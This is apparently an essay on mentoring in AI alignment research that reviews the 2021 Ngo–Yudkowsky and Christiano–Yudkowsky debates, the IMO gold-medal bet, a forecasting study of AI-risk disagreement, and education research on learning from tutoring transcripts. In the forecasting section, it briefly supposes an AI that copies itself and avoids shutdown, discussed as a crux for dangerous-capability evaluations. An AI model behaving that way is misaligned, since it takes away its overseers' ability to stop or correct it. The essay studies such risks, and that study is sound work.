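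Asking someone for a prediction is a good way to find out what they have understood, as a second attempt on 8 September showed. Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing consequentialism, which in these logs means searching for actions or plans that lead to a particular outcome, not the ethical theory. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it produced, and Yudkowsky asked him to predict the answer. Ngo said that if people trained the system by rating its plans, it might learn to make plans that got good ratings instead of good plans.

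That is a serious objection, but Yudkowsky had a different one in mind. A plan that succeeds has to steer events towards a result despite obstacles, and he thought the danger came from that steering, even if the ratings worked perfectly and no matter who or what wrote the plan. If he had just explained himself, Ngo might have mistaken his objection for the one about ratings without either of them noticing. A mentor could use the same question, though it may feel like an oral exam to a junior.

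### Correcting the summaries

After the first two sessions, Ngo summarised both sides in a Google Doc and Yudkowsky commented on the wording. Ngo had written that, according to Yudkowsky, "our alignment techniques will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to giving up, whereas he meant that the techniques weren't on course to be good enough. Ngo changed the line to say that they "will be very far from adequate", and Yudkowsky replied that "will" still made failure sound inevitable. Two days after the first version, Ngo added "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted it.

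The difference in wording matters because a prediction that humanity will fail and a warning that it is failing now call for different research. The second summary had a similar problem. Ngo described consequentialism as "the core concept" that people have trouble with, and Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a", explaining that he talked about consequentialism so much because people kept getting stuck on it. Ngo answered that it had seemed central because it kept coming up, and asked what role it did play.

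Soares tried to end the cycle of corrections in his own notes. He suggested that Ngo write out the points on which Yudkowsky kept correcting him, to show everyone that he had understood them. Yudkowsky thought that many safety properties won't appear by default and that people are unlikely to work out how to build them in time. Soares also suggested that Yudkowsky acknowledge that a summary can reasonably shorten this to "you can't". It helps to have someone in the conversation who can say this to the senior person.

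However, the two checked Ngo's understanding of Yudkowsky more than Yudkowsky's understanding of Ngo. Ngo summarised both positions, and Yudkowsky corrected the half about himself. On 14 September, Soares proposed that each of them paraphrase the other until the other was satisfied. Yudkowsky said he would find this harder than usual, because "epistemic helplessness is something I find painful to type out", and they moved on to another topic. In October he offered a few guesses about Ngo's model, and Ngo corrected at least one. Ngo, who had less status, made most of the effort to understand the other's position. A mentor who wants to know whether they have understood a junior would have to make more of that effort than Yudkowsky did.

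### "Homework exercises"

Yudkowsky explained these difficulties by saying that some of what he knew couldn't be passed on by argument. On 8 September he retold the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students who had learned that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised, but didn't realise that this applied to sunlight reflected from water. Yudkowsky saw the same problem in people who could recite what consequentialism was but failed to recognise it. When he talked someone out of one perpetual motion machine, they would come back with a more complicated one.

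He had needed practice himself. Two examples of powerful optimisation, human intelligence and evolution, hadn't been enough for him to see the general idea. It "clicked" only when he wrote a story about time travel in which events had to arrange themselves so that the loop was consistent.

To understand the idea, Ngo offered to explain Yudkowsky's position back to him, asked where the belief had come from, asked for the closest human example, and offered to switch from sceptical discussion to "learning-mode". Yudkowsky kept returning to how hard the idea was to teach, until Soares suggested that they have the argument anyway and point out the problem whenever it came up.

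On 14 September, in the second log between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked what a utility function is defined over, taking a human as the example. In expected utility theory, a utility function gives each outcome a number that says how much an agent wants it. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average, weighted by probability:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome if action) × U(outcome)

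Yudkowsky replied that for Ngo to share his understanding of the concept, "you would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". He then suggested one exercise, which was to take agents whose choices supposedly don't fit the theory and work out, a few dozen times, how to drain their money through a series of trades.

An example he had given the week before shows how such an exercise works. An agent pays five apples for something, trades that for two oranges, and then trades the two oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple and gained nothing. If an orange is worth x apples to the agent, the first two trades make sense only if 2x is at least 5, and the last only if 2x is at most 4. No value of x satisfies both, so an agent that gave oranges a fixed value would have refused at least one of the trades.

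Yudkowsky also thinks that training an AI hard enough on difficult tasks will remove this sort of waste, and that the resulting AI will behave roughly as if it had a utility function. His argument about AI depends on this further step, which a person could still doubt after becoming very good at the exercise.

Ngo responded with the example of an agent that turns down money because of a concept like honour. Yudkowsky answered that "you" could see honour as a way of steering towards some destination. He meant an outside observer, but Ngo took "you" to mean the agent and objected that people often don't think of such concepts that way. They sorted this out after about ten minutes, so at least one of the misunderstandings that day came from an ambiguous pronoun and could be resolved without homework.

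### Ngo asks for predictions

Later that day, Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as evidence for the theory, since humans had evolved to survive on the savannah, yet had gone to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions that had come true, not for evidence in general.

Yudkowsky said the theory made few new predictions, because common sense already covered most of what it predicts, such as that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and act on both. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex. Nobody is impressed, because everyone already knew it, but the theory still predicts it.

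Ngo agreed that most of a theory's predictions won't be new. But the theory of evolution is powerful enough that people have also derived surprising predictions from it, and he expected the same of any deep theory. When Yudkowsky asked what probability theory had ever predicted, Ngo pointed to applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a prediction, which seemed to him too easy a way to win.

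Ngo's main worry was that people easily become attached to an elegant theory that fits the data they already have. Scientists guard against this by making predictions in advance, and Yudkowsky seemed unconcerned that nobody had done this for expected utility. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and people have already observed both. Someone who refuses to draw conclusions from them will still make predictions about AI, but from theories they haven't stated. Ngo thought that having only two examples made the lack of successful predictions about them a bigger problem.

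Both had a point. Yudkowsky's strongest reply was that he had already lowered his confidence. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he would just tell people that their machine couldn't work. About AI, he said that things look bad but that people should watch for a "miracle", his word for a welcome surprise that his model doesn't predict. But when Ngo had asked earlier in the session how likely such a miracle was to save humanity, Yudkowsky had put it below 10%, largely because he thought people would be unprepared to use a miracle if one came. That still leaves him very confident of disaster, and Ngo was entitled to ask what justified so much confidence.

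Yudkowsky also suspected that Ngo was applying the test selectively. He wondered whether Ngo had asked for detailed predictions when reading *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by Christiano arguing that AI progress would be gradual. It was a fair question. Eleven days later, in a written statement of his views, Ngo marked his own theory down for being "post-hoc" and said he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before GPT-3 and its predecessors appeared.

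The homework claim contains two claims. One is that people need practice to grasp some concepts, which any mathematics teacher would accept. The other is that anyone who had practised enough would share Yudkowsky's fears. An outsider can't check this second claim, because Yudkowsky could tell anyone who did the exercises and still disagreed to do more of them. Ngo was asking for a test that works for people who lack the skill.

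Another obstacle, separate from tacit knowledge, was secrecy. Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI but wouldn't publish them, because they would be dangerous if they were right. He and Ngo discussed what to do about this in their last session, on 4 October. Yudkowsky hoped Ngo could see, without being told the details, that learning any of them would move him toward Yudkowsky's view. As a counterexample, Ngo said he had once found it fairly convincing that AI would take off suddenly because humans had, but had become less convinced after studying how humans diverged from chimpanzees. A listener can't tell whether someone is unable or unwilling to express what they know, and is asked to take it on trust either way.

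### What went wrong

Yudkowsky reread the first log in November and added a note. He had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck and started by addressing those, while Ngo had arrived with questions. As a result, he wrote, he looked evasive, as if he were "weirdly not just directly answering" Ngo's questions. He thought he later answered many of them, but that it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions.

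On 14 September Yudkowsky described an older mistake, from his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI would advance. He had concentrated on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter. AI later made rapid progress without it, simply because people used more computing power. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had trusted one big abstraction too much and was now doing the same with consequentialism. Yudkowsky thought his error was instead "letting myself be influenced by the whole audience that was nodding along" to Hanson. He had considered how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the audience, but had failed to consider that reality might be even further from Hanson's view than his own was.

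The 2021 conversations also had an audience, who read along as the two men typed, and everyone expected the logs to be published. Soares sometimes raised objections on behalf of future readers, which helped. But Ngo said on 8 September that one reason he hadn't gone further into geopolitics was that it seemed "more sensitive for me to make claims about in public". Soares offered to cut sensitive passages. Yudkowsky was reluctant, because the rest of the debate would make less sense without them, and Ngo agreed to talk around such things where possible. The subject they avoided turned out to matter a great deal to the disagreement. Transcripts usually don't show self-censorship, and readers can know about this instance only because Ngo mentioned it.

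The subject came up anyway on 14 September. Ngo suggested that one lesson of Covid was that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous cost to avoid a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic and added, "This isn't sane." Soares warned him about ad hominem remarks and said he might be misreading what Ngo thought. Ngo was in fact showing that someone could read the same events less pessimistically, not making a forecast. He carried on, but a junior researcher who depended on Yudkowsky for a reference might well have dropped the point.

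A factual claim in October received less scrutiny. Ngo suggested that people could build early engines without relying much on deep principles. Yudkowsky said this was historically untrue, because steam engines didn't work until "the math was there". Ngo wrote "Ah, interesting" and moved on to the next question. But Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. Ngo may only have been polite, or short of time. Still, he dropped a reasonable point in response to a confident answer, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soares returned to it.

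### Where they ended

At the end of the 14 September session, Ngo wrote that he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but had not yet changed his mind much. He expected to move somewhat toward them after thinking it over, though probably not most of the way.

Ngo did change his view slightly in October, after asking Yudkowsky to describe the mental steps needed to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky said that people would have to discard old generalisations, find new ways to represent their questions and work out which questions to ask. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, couldn't invent concepts of that kind. Ngo found this "fairly persuasive" and became more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump. The argument also made him expect AGI to take longer, leaving more time to do useful things with narrow systems. He wasn't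 sure how much of the effect came from a vague feeling that intelligence is magic.

Working through one concrete case had done more to convey the idea than several discussions about why it was hard to convey. This supports part of the homework claim, since a worked case is a kind of exercise. It also suggests that Yudkowsky could prescribe more than he thought. In the same session he said that real science passes from mentor to student in "rare lineages and apprenticeships". A few evenings of chat can hardly replace an apprenticeship, but he and Ngo had time for more cases like this one.

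Ngo also made an advance prediction that mathematics is like the board game Go "and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky had much the same sense, at least that mathematics was shallower than science, so they didn't disagree on this prediction. He had already told Ngo that he was "pretty fine with" an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended.

Soares thought two cruxes remained. The first was whether "deep generality" is a useful concept, and whether AI systems will acquire it and quickly become dangerous before safer systems have ended the period of greatest risk. The second was how easy it would be to end that period through politics or with safer AI alone. He suspected the second would have to wait until Ngo had thought more about governance.

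Ngo looked back on the debate in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said that explaining his views on governance to Yudkowsky had shown him how little detail they contained, and that he had begun working on a research agenda to fill the gap. He had also underestimated how much Yudkowsky's position rested on a few deep ideas that fit together. He and Shah, among others, had tried hard to find the precise argument about utility functions and had "basically failed", he thought because there wasn't one. He now saw utility functions as pointing towards a future theory that Yudkowsky could sense but not yet state.

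This reading is more generous than Ngo's first one, but his objection still stands, since nobody can test a theory that doesn't exist yet. He still thought the minds MIRI reasoned about were too idealised for its reasoning to reveal much about the first AGIs. He told AXRP that it was like designing a train by asking what happens as it approaches the speed of light.

In the same interview, Ngo criticised other researchers' proposals for making AI safe. He asked which part of each proposal would prevent a bad outcome, because many seemed only to move the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky had asked him almost the same question on 8 September, about what would make a system that only writes plans safe. Ngo may have been asking this long before they talked. If he did learn this way of testing an argument from Yudkowsky, he did so while still rejecting Yudkowsky's conclusions.

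## Turning a disagreement into forecasts: two tests

Ngo had asked Yudkowsky what his theory had successfully predicted. In the same weeks of 2021, Paul Christiano was asking Yudkowsky for a question about the next few years on which their probabilities would differ. *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's case for gradual progress, argues that weaker systems will have large effects before the strongest ones arrive. Yudkowsky expected modest effects until some system crossed a threshold, and then a very sudden change.

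Christiano wanted the question for two reasons. If Yudkowsky's view was right, Christiano hoped for some sign of it early enough to take it more seriously. If it was wrong, Yudkowsky would get some feedback that might change his mind.

### Looking for a question

*Takeoff Speeds* already contained a test. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about this at the start of their first log, where Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

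That disagreement is clear, but it makes a poor bet, because if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to collect the winnings. They needed to bet on something that would happen sooner, so they argued about the past to find out what each view implied.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the essay was that a system can have 95% of a later system's design but less than 10% of its effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have nearly all of the human brain's design but have made no progress toward reaching the moon. The essay's answer was that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas AI developers try to make useful systems, so AI's usefulness should grow more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. It gives a reason why AI might not repeat what happened with humans, but it doesn't show that progress will be smooth.

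A week later they discussed the board game Go. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016, should have surprised anyone who expected gradual progress. In a log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano looked up the figures and found that Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. He first put DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, five or six years ahead of that trend. After more checking he said ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

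The correction didn't change Christiano's view of AI in general. He thought Go had jumped because few people had been working on it, and that jumps become rarer as a technology turns into a large industry. He expected AI to develop like computers, aircraft or solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky was treating it like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said the Wright brothers' first aeroplane was just as good an example, and that he did expect AI to be different from other technologies. Christiano replied that this didn't seem to come with any short-term predictions.

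Part of the difficulty was that both men expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary. Yudkowsky also thought the timing of advances was very hard to predict, so he spread his probability widely and seldom called a near-term event likely. He did guess that a network the size of GPT-3 could translate Chinese like a native speaker if someone found the right way to train it, but Christiano didn't find this surprising.

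Each was also unsure what the other's view implied. Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model before the world ended. But Christiano also didn't expect that to happen before people had faced the main danger from AI. A mentor and a junior could lose months to this kind of mistake about each other's views, but they can discover it at once by asking each other for a probability.

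### Eight per cent against sixteen

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question they could use, which was how soon an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems in two 4.5-hour sessions. Christiano first thought an AI gold medal was well over five years away. After looking at old problems and medal thresholds, he raised his probability to 8% for a gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% probability that the capability would exist by the end of 2025.

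*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the students' time limits. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as exactly 16%.

Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Few people in these debates make such commitments, which make a result much harder to explain away.

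In July 2025 two companies reached the threshold. OpenAI announced that its model had scored 35 out of 42 points by solving five of the six problems without tools or internet access, a result discussed in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). Three former medallists had graded the proofs. The contest's own graders gave Google DeepMind's system the same score, and neither system solved problem 6.

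Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, judged that the bet was less than clear-cut because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which didn't happen. But the bet was about gold, and a commenter under Christiano's post reported that the prediction market on it had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

Before the result, Christiano explained on the page for that market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, why his first guess was so low. He called it a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are. He thought this bias and a wish to be consistent had also held down his final figure. He had competed at the Olympiad himself, so knowing the subject may have made his forecast worse.

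In a 2022 comment on Christiano's post, a former olympiad juror foresaw how the gold might come about. The juror pointed out that some years have five fairly tractable problems and one terrible one, and that in such a year a program might score 35 points without being remotely able to solve problem 6.

2025 was such a year. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), five of the contest's problems were easy or medium by one coach's ratings, which had happened only once before since 2000. Google's model had already solved a harder problem in May. Epoch AI concluded that the systems had become more reliable, since each had one attempt and wrote five proofs without gaps, but that the medal gave little evidence about new abilities.

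### How far one medal should move an observer

Suppose an observer wants to know whose forecasts to trust. The two stated probabilities give a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one person made the result than the other did:

new odds for Yudkowsky = old odds × (0.16 ÷ 0.08) = old odds × 2

If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.91, slightly in Christiano's favour.

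| Trust in Yudkowsky's forecasts before | After a gold | If there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

Christiano called this doubling one "bit" of credit. He first suggested that people should actually double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A commenter thought that was far too much for a question on which neither man had spent much effort, and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote.

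The commenter argues that the figures describe two people's guesses about olympiad problems, but the observer mostly cares about how suddenly AI will transform the world. Suppose the observer sees a one in four chance that the figures follow from the two views of AI, and thinks that otherwise both views imply the same 12%. The probability of a gold medal is then 13% under Yudkowsky's view and 11% under Christiano's. The ratio falls to about 1.2, so a gold medal would move an observer who started at 50% on Yudkowsky's view to 54%.

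That seems closer to the right size. Christiano had written that the bet provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had been working on automated proofs, or about extrapolating trends, since there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

Deciding between the two men would also take many bets like this one. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, Christiano would win such a bet 84% of the time, and each bet would provide, on average, about a twentieth of a bit of evidence for Yudkowsky. Reaching odds of ten to one in his favor takes 3.3 bits, so an observer who started undecided would need more than sixty independent bets.

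### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran a larger test in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024) and in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

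They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other two sceptics and all 11 concerned participants were experts on AI or its risks. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, referred some of the concerned participants, and others came through the effective altruism community.

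The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Their main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that they could learn something long before 2100.

The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Almost all of the movement in percentage points was on the concerned side. The shifts in odds were closer in size, because the sceptics' odds rose by about a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. But the concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics', and many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their forecasts.

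The cruxes did little better. The researchers expect one of the best to close about 5% of the gap when it resolves, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

### What a crux is worth

The researchers ranked questions partly by "value of information", meaning how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast. They compared each question with an imaginary oracle that reveals whether AI causes a catastrophe. For at least half of the people in each group, at least one question had at least 5 to 10% of the oracle's value.

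Information theory has a standard way to calculate such a percentage. It measures the uncertainty in a probability *p* as

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 at 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. If *q* is the chance that the answer to the crux is yes, then

value of the crux = H(forecast now) − [q × H(forecast if yes) + (1 − q) × H(forecast if no)]

The oracle would remove all of the uncertainty, so it is worth H(forecast now).

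For example, a concerned participant might put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 50% chance that an evaluator will find, by 2030, an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If one does, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if not, she will lower it to 10%. Her uncertainty is now 0.722 bits. Once she knows what the evaluator found, it will be 0.881 or 0.469 bits, which averages 0.675. The crux therefore reduces her uncertainty by 0.047 bits on average, about 6.5% of the reduction from an oracle that told her whether catastrophe will happen.

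So a question that could halve someone's forecast, or raise it by half, is worth only 6.5% as much as the oracle, which makes the study's 5 to 10% more impressive than it seems.

But a crux can matter a lot to one person without reducing the expected gap between the two people's estimates. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% also thinks the two answers are equally likely, and would move to 0.15% if the answer is yes or 0.05% if it is no. The gap is now 19.9 points. It would become 29.85 points after a yes and 9.95 after a no, which still averages 19.9.

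This happens with any figures as long as the two agree on how likely the crux is. Each person's possible future forecasts must average out to the present one, so the expected gap can't shrink. Resolving a crux can be expected to bring two people's forecasts closer only if they disagree about the crux itself, as the junior and senior did in the earlier double crux example, where one gave the claim 86% and the other 14%. To capture this, Rosenberg and colleagues are exploring a measure of how far one group would move if the other were right about how likely a crux is.

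The self-copying example resembles one of the strongest cruxes the study found, which was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar evaluator would find such dangerous abilities by 2030. This mattered to both groups because the sceptics mostly didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned group would relax somewhat if years of progress passed without one. Otherwise, the two groups' best cruxes were largely different. The concerned group's tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Investigating one group's doubts would therefore often not change the other group's views.

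Most of the questions resolve in 2030. In late 2026 it is too early to say which group forecast better.

### Why they stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding didn't explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. But a summary can be accurate on every point it contains and still omit the one that matters most to the other side. A commenter on the study noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

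The two groups mostly agreed about the near future, or at least the questions they found about it explained little of the gap between them. They also agreed about some of the more distant future. Both put the chance that AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at around 90%. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including harm short of extinction, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

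The large difference was over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. These forecasts locate the disagreement well but don't explain why the sceptics expect the change four centuries later.

The researchers' most fundamental explanation for the disagreement is a difference in worldview. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One commenter doubted that this was a general difference in how the two groups think, since nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that predicting a break with history requires a longer argument than predicting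 more of the same.

The second commenter may well be right, but that wouldn't make the long argument any more reliable. Conceptual alignment researchers mostly produce multi-step arguments, so they should take the sceptics' distrust seriously.

Social pressure is harder to rule out. One highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following peers can be sensible, since the views of well-informed peers are evidence. But people may also be waiting for their own side's permission to change their minds, and eight weeks of talking to the other side wouldn't do much about that.

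How the researchers chose participants also explains some of the result. They picked people who already disagreed strongly on a famous question, so anyone the usual arguments could easily persuade had probably changed their mind before the study began. A junior researcher who first encountered the question a month ago is likely to be much easier to persuade, for good reasons or bad.

Scientists who run experiments with their opponents don't often convert each other either. In a survey of such scientists, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted and 24% that nobody's had. Another 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of these said the work had shown when each side's theory holds, which is useful even if nobody changes sides. Because respondents were reporting on their own open-mindedness,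 the true rate of persuasion could be lower.

### Forecasts in a mentoring pair

Understanding a view, agreeing with it and being right are separate outcomes, so a mentor has to check each one. Participants in the forecasting study mostly came to understand the opposing view without agreeing with it. Christiano conceded a bet to Yudkowsky, but that didn't make Yudkowsky right about how AI will transform the world.

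A mentor can check understanding by asking the junior for a summary, and should also ask which point is most important, given what the sceptics left out. Agreement is a poor substitute for this check. Superforecasters didn't come round to the other side's view in 80 hours, so if a junior adopts the senior's view after one hour, the mentor should at least wonder whether the argument was the reason.

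Showing whose judgment is better takes a track record, and a pair can start one more easily than Christiano and Yudkowsky did. Suppose a junior thinks a new definition has a 75% chance of surviving two weeks of people looking for counterexamples, and the senior thinks it has a 25% chance. The likelihood ratio will be 3 to 1 in the junior's favour if the definition survives and 3 to 1 in the senior's if it fails. Either result gives stronger evidence than the Olympiad bet did, because their probabilities are further apart and neither outcome is very unlikely.

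The senior and junior researchers should both write down their forecasts before comparing them. Otherwise, the junior's may drift towards the senior's, leaving no disagreement to test. Someone other than the senior should also help decide whether a counterexample is real.

This works best for small claims. Whether a research direction is worth years of work won't be settled in two weeks, and success with small claims may not carry over to that question. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the same problem about their own study. They ask how far anyone should trust a group's forecast for 2100 if that group turns out to be right about AI in 2030, and they don't have an answer. A junior faces much the same question when a mentor who is usually right about definitions advises dropping the project.

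## What readers learn from transcripts of experts reasoning

Few junior researchers will get to argue at length with someone like Yudkowsky, but anyone can read the 2021 logs. If readers gain some research judgment from them, thousands of people could learn from a single conversation.

One argument for transcripts is that they can show reasoning that finished papers leave out. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the sociologist Harry Collins compares most descriptions of scientific work to a finished ship in a bottle, where nobody can see how the ship got in. A conceptual paper usually gives the definition that survived, leaves out the ones that failed, and addresses objections in whatever order reads best.

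In a transcript, a reader can see which objection came first, what a speaker dropped after hearing the reply, and what each speaker accepted as an answer. About a minute after Ngo suggested having an AI do alignment research, Yudkowsky raised an objection about what the AI would have to think about. He might have made the same point in a paper, but readers wouldn't have known it was his first objection.

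All this assumes that people can learn a skill by watching others use it. Education researchers have tested that with physics and biology students.

### Watching someone else learn

*Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively* (Chi, Roy and Hausmann, 2008) compared five ways of learning to solve mechanics problems. An instructor with 30 years' experience tutored ten students individually on three problems in filmed sessions. Ten pairs of other students each watched one of the tapes while trying to solve the same problems together. The remaining students watched a tape alone, worked in pairs with a textbook, or studied the textbook alone. *Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively* (Chi and Roy, 2006), an early report on the experiment, gives the scores for deeper understanding, adjusted for what the students knew beforehand.

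| What the students did | Score |
|---|---|
| Worked with the tutor | 62.1% |
| Watched a tutoring tape in pairs | 59.5% |
| Worked in pairs with a textbook | 50.9% |
| Watched a tutoring tape alone | 43.5% |
| Studied a textbook alone | 41.1% |

The pairs who watched a tape did about as well as the tutored students on the tapes, and both groups did significantly better than the other three. The groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between watching a tape and being tutored.

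Someone who reads a transcript alone most resembles the students who watched alone, who scored barely higher than those who studied the textbook. But Chi and Roy also divided the students who watched alone by how active they were, based on things like how often they stopped or rewound the tape and wrote on the board. The active ones averaged 54.2% and the passive ones 37.7%. Nobody had told them how active to be, so the active ones may have scored higher just because they were keener.

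Muldner, Lam and Chi (2014), in *Comparing Learning from Observing and from Human Tutoring*, tried the same idea with diffusion, the process by which a drop of dye spreads through water. Diffusion is closer to conceptual research than mechanics is, because a stubborn misconception makes it hard to learn. One student told the tutor that the molecules were "trying to reach equilibrium". Each molecule actually moves at random, and the even colour results from all of their movements together.

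In their first study, ten university students had a tutor. Another forty worked in pairs, with twenty watching the tutoring and twenty watching the same tutors lecture. On questions that applied the idea to unfamiliar situations, those who watched the tutoring improved about as much as those who had a tutor. Those who watched a lecture showed no significant improvement. Only one of the five tutors had much experience of tutoring, so a useful recording may not require a master teacher.

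The second study, with 40 younger students, didn't replicate the result. These students learned less from watching than from having a tutor, and they learned no more from tutoring tapes than from lectures. They also said rather little to their partners. *Learning by Observing Tutorial Dialogue versus Monologue Collaboratively or Alone* (Muldner, Dybvig and colleagues, 2011) had found a similar limit in an earlier experiment with 65 eighth-graders. Pairs achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement, and students who watched alone achieved 5.5%. But on questions that required inferences well beyond the video, the average was only 2%.

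That last figure should worry anyone who hopes to learn research from a transcript, since research consists almost entirely of such questions. The university students did answer some of them correctly, so perhaps people need some background before they can learn more from a dialogue than what the speakers said.

### Why watching helps, when it does

Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017), in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, reexamined the university students' recordings to find out what had made the difference. They counted the tutors' probing questions, detailed feedback and gestures, and the recorded students' mistakes and questions. None of these predicted how much the viewers learned.

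Watchers who made a larger number of relevant comments to their partners tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.50. Those who watched tutoring made about 45 such comments each, compared with 28 for those who watched a lecture.

Only ten pairs watched the tutoring, so the analysis could have missed a real effect of what the tutors did. The correlation also pools both kinds of video, so it may partly reflect that one group talked more and learned more. But it fits a 2001 experiment that Chi and colleagues describe, in which the researchers forbade tutors to explain anything or give feedback. The tutors could only ask questions like "What were you thinking there?", and their students learned just as much.

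Evidence from university courses is more encouraging for people who read alone. *Learning from watching dialog and monolog videos in online STEM courses* (Qian, Hong and Chi, 2024) compared videos of tutoring with videos of lectures. Among 416 biology students, those who watched tutoring scored 69.1% on the final test and those who watched lectures scored 65.7%. The gap was the same size whether students watched alone or in pairs. In a mathematics course, where all 74 students watched alone, the gap was larger, at 57.8% against 46.2%.

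The instructors in these videos told everyone to pause and work on a similar problem, and the worksheets counted as coursework. That may be why students who watched tutoring alone did almost as well as those who watched it in pairs. The tutoring videos also ran longer than the lectures, by about ten minutes on average in biology, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra time.

### How far this carries over to alignment theory

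Physics tutors and test markers know the answers, and the students worked on problems that someone else had chosen. None of these experiments measured whether watching made anyone better at choosing problems.

The questioner was also a student much like the watchers. Qian and colleagues suggest that this helps, because watchers find a fellow student easier to understand than an expert. In the 2021 logs, Ngo asked most of the questions, and a newcomer might have had different difficulties with Yudkowsky's argument. A newcomer might learn more from a log of a mentor talking to another newcomer, but people have less reason to publish such logs, and publication is riskier for the newcomer.

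Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with research transcripts. It would be hard to write the test.

### What doesn't reach the page

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that people know more than they can put into words. Cyclists who start to fall to one side steer towards that side, but few could state that rule. In a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi describes an apprentice who watches a master at work and picks up the rules of the craft, including some that the master doesn't know. He thought the apprentice has to "submit to authority" to learn this way, trusting the master and imitating without criticising.

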